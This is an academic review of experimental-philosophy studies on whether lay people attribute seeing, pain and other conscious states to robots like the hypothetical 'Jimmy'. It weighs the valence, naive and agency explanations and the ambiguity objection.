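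The evidence on hallucinated pain is similar. In a study by Reuter, Dustin Phillips and Sytsma, Jenny takes an antidepressant in the morning and later feels as if there is a pain in her ankle. 65% of participants said it was possible that she had merely hallucinated the pain. Some may have meant only that nothing was wrong with her ankle. Someone who thinks Jenny really was in pain, but for no physical reason, might also call the pain "hallucinated".

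For a different kind of evidence, Reuter searched a large collection of texts to see how people talk about pain. He found that they tend to say they "feel" a mild pain but "have" a strong one. Similarly, they tend to say how a colour or smell seems when the impression is weak, and to state it as a fact when the impression is strong. Reuter and Sytsma found the same pattern in German.

### From unfelt pains to pains in the body

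An unfelt pain could be an unconscious mental state, as some philosophers believe, rather than a pain in the body. Reuter and Sytsma accept that their results do not by themselves exclude this. The naive account depends on the stronger claim that lay people locate the pain in the damaged part of the body.

Studies of referred pain, which people feel somewhere other than where the damage is, provide more direct evidence. When researchers asked Americans and South Koreans where such a pain was, large majorities in both groups placed it in the body, either where it was felt or where the damage was, and few placed it in the mind.

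Critics of the bodily view do not generally claim that ordinary people agree with the philosophers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pain describes two conflicting threads in the common-sense idea of pain. One treats pains as things in body parts, as when someone reports a throbbing pain in the left thigh, and the other treats pain as an experience.

Three groups of critics have developed this thought, as Reuter sets out:

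- Emma Borg and colleagues argue that the ordinary concept of pain is "polyeidic", meaning that it has several strands, some centred on the mind and others on the body.
- Tim Salomons and colleagues found in experiments that people's views of pain depend strongly on the context.
- Michelle Liu argues that the word "pain" has several related meanings, much as "book" can mean either a heavy object or the story inside it.

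Reuter replies that none of this saves the standard philosophical view as an account of what ordinary people think. The reply seems right, but it doesn't save the naive account either. If people move between two ways of thinking about pain, Sytsma needs them to be thinking of the body when they read about Jimmy. The story about the electric shock might encourage that, but the question "Did Jimmy feel pain?" might direct their attention to what, if anything, the shock was like for the robot. They could answer no for that reason.

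Wyrwa adds that this kind of research on colours and pains starts by assuming that lay people lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness. The naive account fits that assumption well, since people who attend to boxes and injured limbs have little reason to think about experience itself. But it does not establish the assumption, because a person could believe both that the red is on the box and that there is something it is like to see it.

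### What each explanation predicts for Jimmy

The four explanations lead to different predictions about the same robot. The table uses the usual story, in which Jimmy has a camera and a job moving coloured boxes. For the AGENCY model, the table shows the prediction for people's first inclination, because the model makes no clear prediction about what they will say after reflecting.

| Explanation | Sees blue | Feels pain | Feels anger | Smells banana |
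|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence account | Yes | No | No | No |
| AGENCY model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot's function | Yes | Probably no | Probably no | No clear prediction unless its job involves smells |
| Naive account | Yes | No | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| What lay people said | Mostly yes | Mostly no | Mostly no | Less willing than for a neutral chemical |

The valence account fits the bottom row better than its rivals do, which helps explain its appeal in 2010. But it has trouble with experiments that changed something other than the mental state, such as the material of Susan's hand, and with experiments that found no effect of valence where the account predicts one.

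The largest gap in the naive account is its failure to explain the answers about anger. Reuter notes that lay people, like experts, regard emotions as mental states. Anger is therefore not a quality in the body for Jimmy to perceive, so the reason for denying that Jimmy feels pain does not apply to anger. Sytsma could appeal to the common belief that robots have no emotions, but that belief would explain the answers about anger without the naive account, and it might explain the answers about pain too.

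It is also unclear whether people think of smells as they think of colours. If they do, they should take the smell to be in the banana and Jimmy to be able to smell it, given a suitable sensor, which would not fit the 2010 answers. But people gave far fewer realist answers about taste than about colour, and smell may be closer to taste. Buckwalter and Phelan's results also make it doubtful that the 2010 difference between banana and the chemical depended much on how pleasant the smells were.

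Function and bodily material are harder to tell apart, because Jimmy is made of metal and also has no use for pain. An experimenter could vary the two separately. If people were more willing to ascribe pain to a robot that did the same box-moving job but had soft, bioengineered skin, that would favour the naive account, unless they assumed the skin was meant to help it avoid injury. If they were more willing to ascribe pain to a metal robot built to protect itself from damage, that would favour Buckwalter and Phelan.

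## Since 2014: does a robot that "sees" have an experience?

The valence account and the naive account both assume that people who say Jimmy sees red are attributing the same kind of state to the robot as they would to a human. Critics object that "sees red" has two meanings, and that lay people had in mind the one that does not involve experience. In *'Experience', Ordinary and Philosophical*, Sytsma and Fischer describe this ambiguity objection as the most prominent criticism of the 2010 study and list Chalmers, Peressini, and Fiala and colleagues among its supporters.

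### Two meanings of "sees red"

A traffic engineer might say that a red-light camera sees when the light is red, meaning only that it picks up the colour and responds to it. A driver waiting at the light also picks up the colour, but there is something it is like for the driver to look at it. Sytsma and Fischer call the first reading of "see" informational and the second phenomenal.

McLaughlin and Rose argue in *On the Matter of Robot Minds* (2018) that seeing without experience may also occur in nature. They doubt that there is anything it is like to be a butterfly, even though butterflies can recognise a colour as the same when the light changes. They also mention complete blindsight, in which people see things without any visual experience of them.

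If lay people had the informational reading in mind, they were willing to say that Jimmy saw red because seeing, in that sense, requires no experience. They would have denied that it felt pain because pain does require experience. Someone with the concept of phenomenal consciousness would answer the same way, so the contrast between red and pain would no longer support the negative hypothesis. The valence account would also have less to explain, since people might have denied Jimmy pain simply because pain has to be felt, whether or not it is unpleasant.

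The 2010 results about smell are harder to explain this way. "Smell" has an informational reading too, as when someone says that a machine can smell a gas leak. If participants had that reading in mind, they should have been equally willing to say that Jimmy smelled banana and that it smelled the unfamiliar chemical. A critic would also have to show that bananas make people think of experience and chemicals don't.

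Sytsma and Machery had anticipated the objection in 2010. They replied that if "sees red" were ambiguous, participants should have divided roughly evenly, but most said that Jimmy saw red. McLaughlin and Rose answer that the story favours the informational reading. This seems right, since ambiguous words seldom divide readers evenly. In a story about fishing, nearly everyone takes "bank" to mean the side of the river. Similarly, Jimmy only has to tell colours apart to do its job of finding a coloured box.

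But philosophers read the same story and were less willing than lay people to say that Jimmy saw red. A critic can attribute this to philosophers' training, since "seeing red" is a stock example of a phenomenally conscious state in philosophy. The objection therefore assumes that the story led lay people to one reading and that training led philosophers to the other. Neither assumption is far-fetched, but the 2010 answers cannot confirm them.

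McLaughlin and Rose also object to the valence account more directly. They do not see how a state could be pleasant or unpleasant for someone unless there were something it was like to be in that state. If they are right, people who judge by valence are judging by one aspect of phenomenal character. But a person could keep track of what hurts and what pleases without having a general idea that also covers the neutral experience of seeing red, and the negative hypothesis denies only that lay people have this general idea.

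### Telling people what an experiencer is

Philosophers can call either a mental state or the being that has it phenomenally conscious. Peressini calls such a being an "experiencer". He doubted that lay people regard robots as experiencers at all, an issue that comes before the question about red. His 2014 experiments therefore tested how lay people understand both phenomenally conscious states and experiencers.

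He had to explain the word "experiencer" before he could ask participants about it. In the instructions, which Wyrwa quotes, participants read that conscious human beings have an "inner life" and that there is something it is like to be each of us. They also read that thermostats, burglar alarms and bread machines have no inner life, even though these devices can monitor conditions around them and make things happen at the right time.

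Peressini drew three conclusions:

- Robots and other "artificial experiencers" are of limited use for studying how people understand experience.
- Lay people's idea of subjective experience differs from the standard philosophical one, which is based on qualia (the qualities that experiences are supposed to have for whoever has them).
- Lay people's intuitions do support an idea of qualia, but one on which qualia are physical.

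The second conclusion is close to what Sytsma and Machery had argued. They disagree with the third, because they deny that lay people sort states by their phenomenal character at all. Even if Peressini is right, his results do little to help philosophers who use common sense to support the hard problem, because people who think of qualia as physical have less reason to expect a physical explanation to leave them out.

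Sytsma responded to both Peressini and the ambiguity objection in general. *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection* (Sytsma, 2018) argues that Peressini's data do not undermine the 2010 conclusion. One reason to think so, which Wyrwa takes from Sytsma's earlier review *Attributions of Consciousness* (2014), is that Peressini's participants had just learned what "experiencer" meant, so their answers may show how people apply a new concept rather than whether they already had it.

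The criticism is serious because the instructions contrasted people with burglar alarms, which taught participants to distinguish having experiences from merely monitoring the surroundings. The experiment needed participants to have that distinction already. Peressini could reply that people can follow such a short explanation only if they already half-understand the idea. But people can also learn what a prime number is in a few sentences, and we don't conclude from this that they already had the concept.

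### Did Jimmy "experience" red?

In *No Problem*, Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) tried to rule out the informational reading by changing one word. Their cross-cultural study kept the original questions about whether Jimmy or Timmy saw red or felt pain and, as Wyrwa explains, added four versions that asked whether the robot or the human was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain". They expected "experience" to make participants think of experience even if "see" did not, because philosophers often use the word to mean phenomenal consciousness.

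The new wording produced the same pattern as in 2010. Lay people tended to say that the robot, Jimmy, saw red and experienced red, but were reluctant to say that it felt pain or experienced pain. If participants had been willing to say only that Jimmy detected red, and had understood "experiencing" as philosophers do, they should have been more reluctant to say that it experienced red.

They probably did not understand the word that way, though, and much of the evidence comes from Sytsma's later work. Sytsma and Fischer sorted uses of "experience" and "experiences" in samples of ordinary, academic and philosophical English. In ordinary English, the words mostly referred to knowledge, sources of knowledge, or public events. Someone might have twenty years' experience of teaching, for instance, or call a water birth a great experience. Uses that referred to mental states were almost absent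 from ordinary English and were the most common only in the philosophy of mind.

Participants may have taken "experiencing red" to mean encountering something red, or as an odd way of saying "seeing red". Sytsma and Ozdemir's test does not rule out either reading, but it does make the simplest form of the ambiguity objection, that the results are due entirely to the word "see", harder to defend.

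Sytsma and Fischer's findings also give some support to the negative hypothesis. If phenomenal consciousness were as central and obvious as many philosophers think, one would expect ordinary English to have a word for it, and "experience" was the best candidate. But a missing word is weak evidence of a missing concept. English speakers easily understand the idea of the day after tomorrow, for example, even though they have no everyday word for it.

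Chalmers replied to Sytsma and Ozdemir that lay people might have several narrower concepts, so that they understand what it is like to be in pain and what it is like to see red without having one concept that covers both. Wyrwa replies that this is a different question, since philosophers who call phenomenal consciousness obvious mean the general feature, not the feel of one kind of state. Wyrwa's reply counts against the claim that phenomenal consciousness is obvious, but it does not show that lay people would find nothing puzzling about consciousness. Someone could wonder why a damaged nerve should hurt without ever having thought about colours.

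If experimenters use everyday words to settle the matter, participants may not think about experience at all, as perhaps happened with "experiencing red". But experimenters who explain what they mean may teach participants the concept they are testing for, as Peressini may have done. Wyrwa notes that researchers have yet to develop a way of pointing lay people to the phenomenal side of a mental state without using philosophical jargon or introducing new concepts.

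### Robots that behave like living things

McLaughlin and Rose asked whether a robot "feels a sensation" of something, a wording that is harder to take in the informational sense. They wanted to know whether lay people agree that any two beings that behave exactly alike must, by the laws of nature, also be alike in what they consciously experience.

Participants read about a fictional Japanese company, Kymoto, that builds robots out of silicon and steel. Each robot looks and behaves just like a living thing: a newborn baby, a koala, a praying mantis or a Venus flytrap. The robot baby cries when someone pinches it, and its diapers need changing. It has silicon chips in place of neurons, but nobody could tell it from a human baby by spending a day with it.

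The same things then happened to both twins. In the story about the babies, a bee stung them, a fly landed on their noses, they lay in the sun on a warm day, and someone pressed on their arms. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they agreed that each twin felt a sensation of pain, itch, warmth or pressure.

The first study recruited 100 people online and kept the 81 who answered every comprehension question correctly. They gave much higher ratings to the living things than to the robots. Whether something was a robot or a living thing accounted for about 76% of the variation in ratings that was not due to the study's other factors (F(1, 80) = 249.36, p < .001). The kind of sensation had a smaller effect. More people attributed the sensations to the Venus flytrap than to the robot baby, even though the robot behaves exactly like a baby. McLaughlin and Rose suggest that people see the plant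 as made of material more like ours, but they say this needs testing.

The results are a problem for the valence account because the questions went beyond pain and itch. Lying in the sun is usually pleasant, but a press on the arm need not be pleasant or unpleasant. The account therefore gives little reason to expect people to deny that the robot feels pressure, yet participants largely denied that silicon robots have the sensations they attributed to living things. The naive account can explain the denial of pain, but it has more difficulty explaining the denial of warmth, because people could easily think of warmth as being in the air or the sunlight, where the robot could detect it.

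The ambiguity objection explains the denials differently. Many machines respond to pressure and warmth, so the denials suggest that participants were not thinking about detection. Perhaps they would also have denied that Jimmy had a "visual sensation" of red, but McLaughlin and Rose did not ask about seeing. Participants also rated each robot immediately before its living twin, after reading how different the two were inside, which may have led them to exaggerate the difference.

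The second study bears on the dispute over fast and deliberate processing. It used the same materials, and the 170 people whose answers McLaughlin and Rose kept also took the Cognitive Reflection Test, the three puzzles that Sytsma and Machery had used. Overall, those who solved all three were slightly less willing to attribute feelings to the robots, but the effect depended on which living thing the robot resembled.

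Sytsma and Machery had found no connection between scores on these puzzles and people's willingness to say that Jimmy sees. Together, the results fit the idea that reflection makes people less likely to attribute feelings to robots but not less likely to say that robots see. This would help the AGENCY model explain why people deny Jimmy's pain. McLaughlin and Rose think the AGENCY model may be right about quick reactions, while considered judgments about feeling also depend on what a thing is made of.

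### How people group mental capacities

Wyrwa's complaint that the 2010 study covered a narrow range of states applies to the whole field. He tabulated 16 papers from 2008 to 2021, and none covered every type of state that philosophers call phenomenally conscious. Psychologists have run broader surveys, in which people rate many capacities and researchers look for groups of capacities whose ratings rise and fall together.

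The best-known survey is by Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007). As Reuter describes it, more than 1,200 people compared pairs of characters and judged, for example, whether a frog or a fetus was more capable of feeling hunger. The characters included humans at several stages of life, animals, God and a robot. The researchers found two groups of capacities. "Experience" included hunger, fear, pain and pleasure, and "Agency" included planning, memory and thought. According to a 2017 Econlib blog post, Experience accounted for 88% of the variation and Agency for 8%, and the robot scored almost zero on Experience.

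The post took this score to mean that most people think the robot is not conscious at all. It disagreed with the economist Robin Hanson, who had pointed out that the robot was rated low on capacities such as pain, pleasure, rage and desire. Hanson's more limited reading is safer because, as Reuter notes, the survey had no question about seeing colours. A robot could score near zero on Experience even if everyone thought it saw red.

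Two later projects each found three groups of mental capacities. Weisman and colleagues (2017) called theirs Body, Heart and Mind. Malle (2019) proposed Affect, Moral and Mental Regulation, and Reality Interaction. Both separate pain from seeing, but they differ on whether they group pain with emotions.

| Survey | Pain | Emotions such as pride | Seeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray and colleagues, 2007 | Experience | Experience | Not included |
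| Weisman and colleagues, 2017 | Body | Heart | Mind |
| Malle, 2019 | Affect | Affect | Reality Interaction |

The separation of pain from seeing supports the negative hypothesis, as the 2010 answers did. But a defender of the ambiguity objection would expect the same result. In the three-part surveys, seeing falls into the same group as thinking and dealing with the world, as one would expect if people think of seeing as a way of getting information.

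Malle's groups fit the valence account better than Weisman's do. If valence mattered most to people, bodily feelings and emotions should form a single group, as they do in Malle's Affect. Weisman separates Body from Heart, which suggests that people also care whether a state belongs to a living body. That is equally consistent with the naive account's treatment of pain and with a general belief about biology.

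These surveys can explain only so much about Jimmy, because robots were among the beings that Gray's and Weisman's participants judged. Capacities fall into different groups when people attribute them to different beings. If people already think that robots perceive but do not feel, their answers will help to separate perceiving from feeling. The groups may then partly restate the robot finding that the valence account and its rivals need to explain.

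No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested the contrast between seeing red and feeling pain by asking people to rate both perceptual states and pleasant or unpleasant ones in robots or chatbots.
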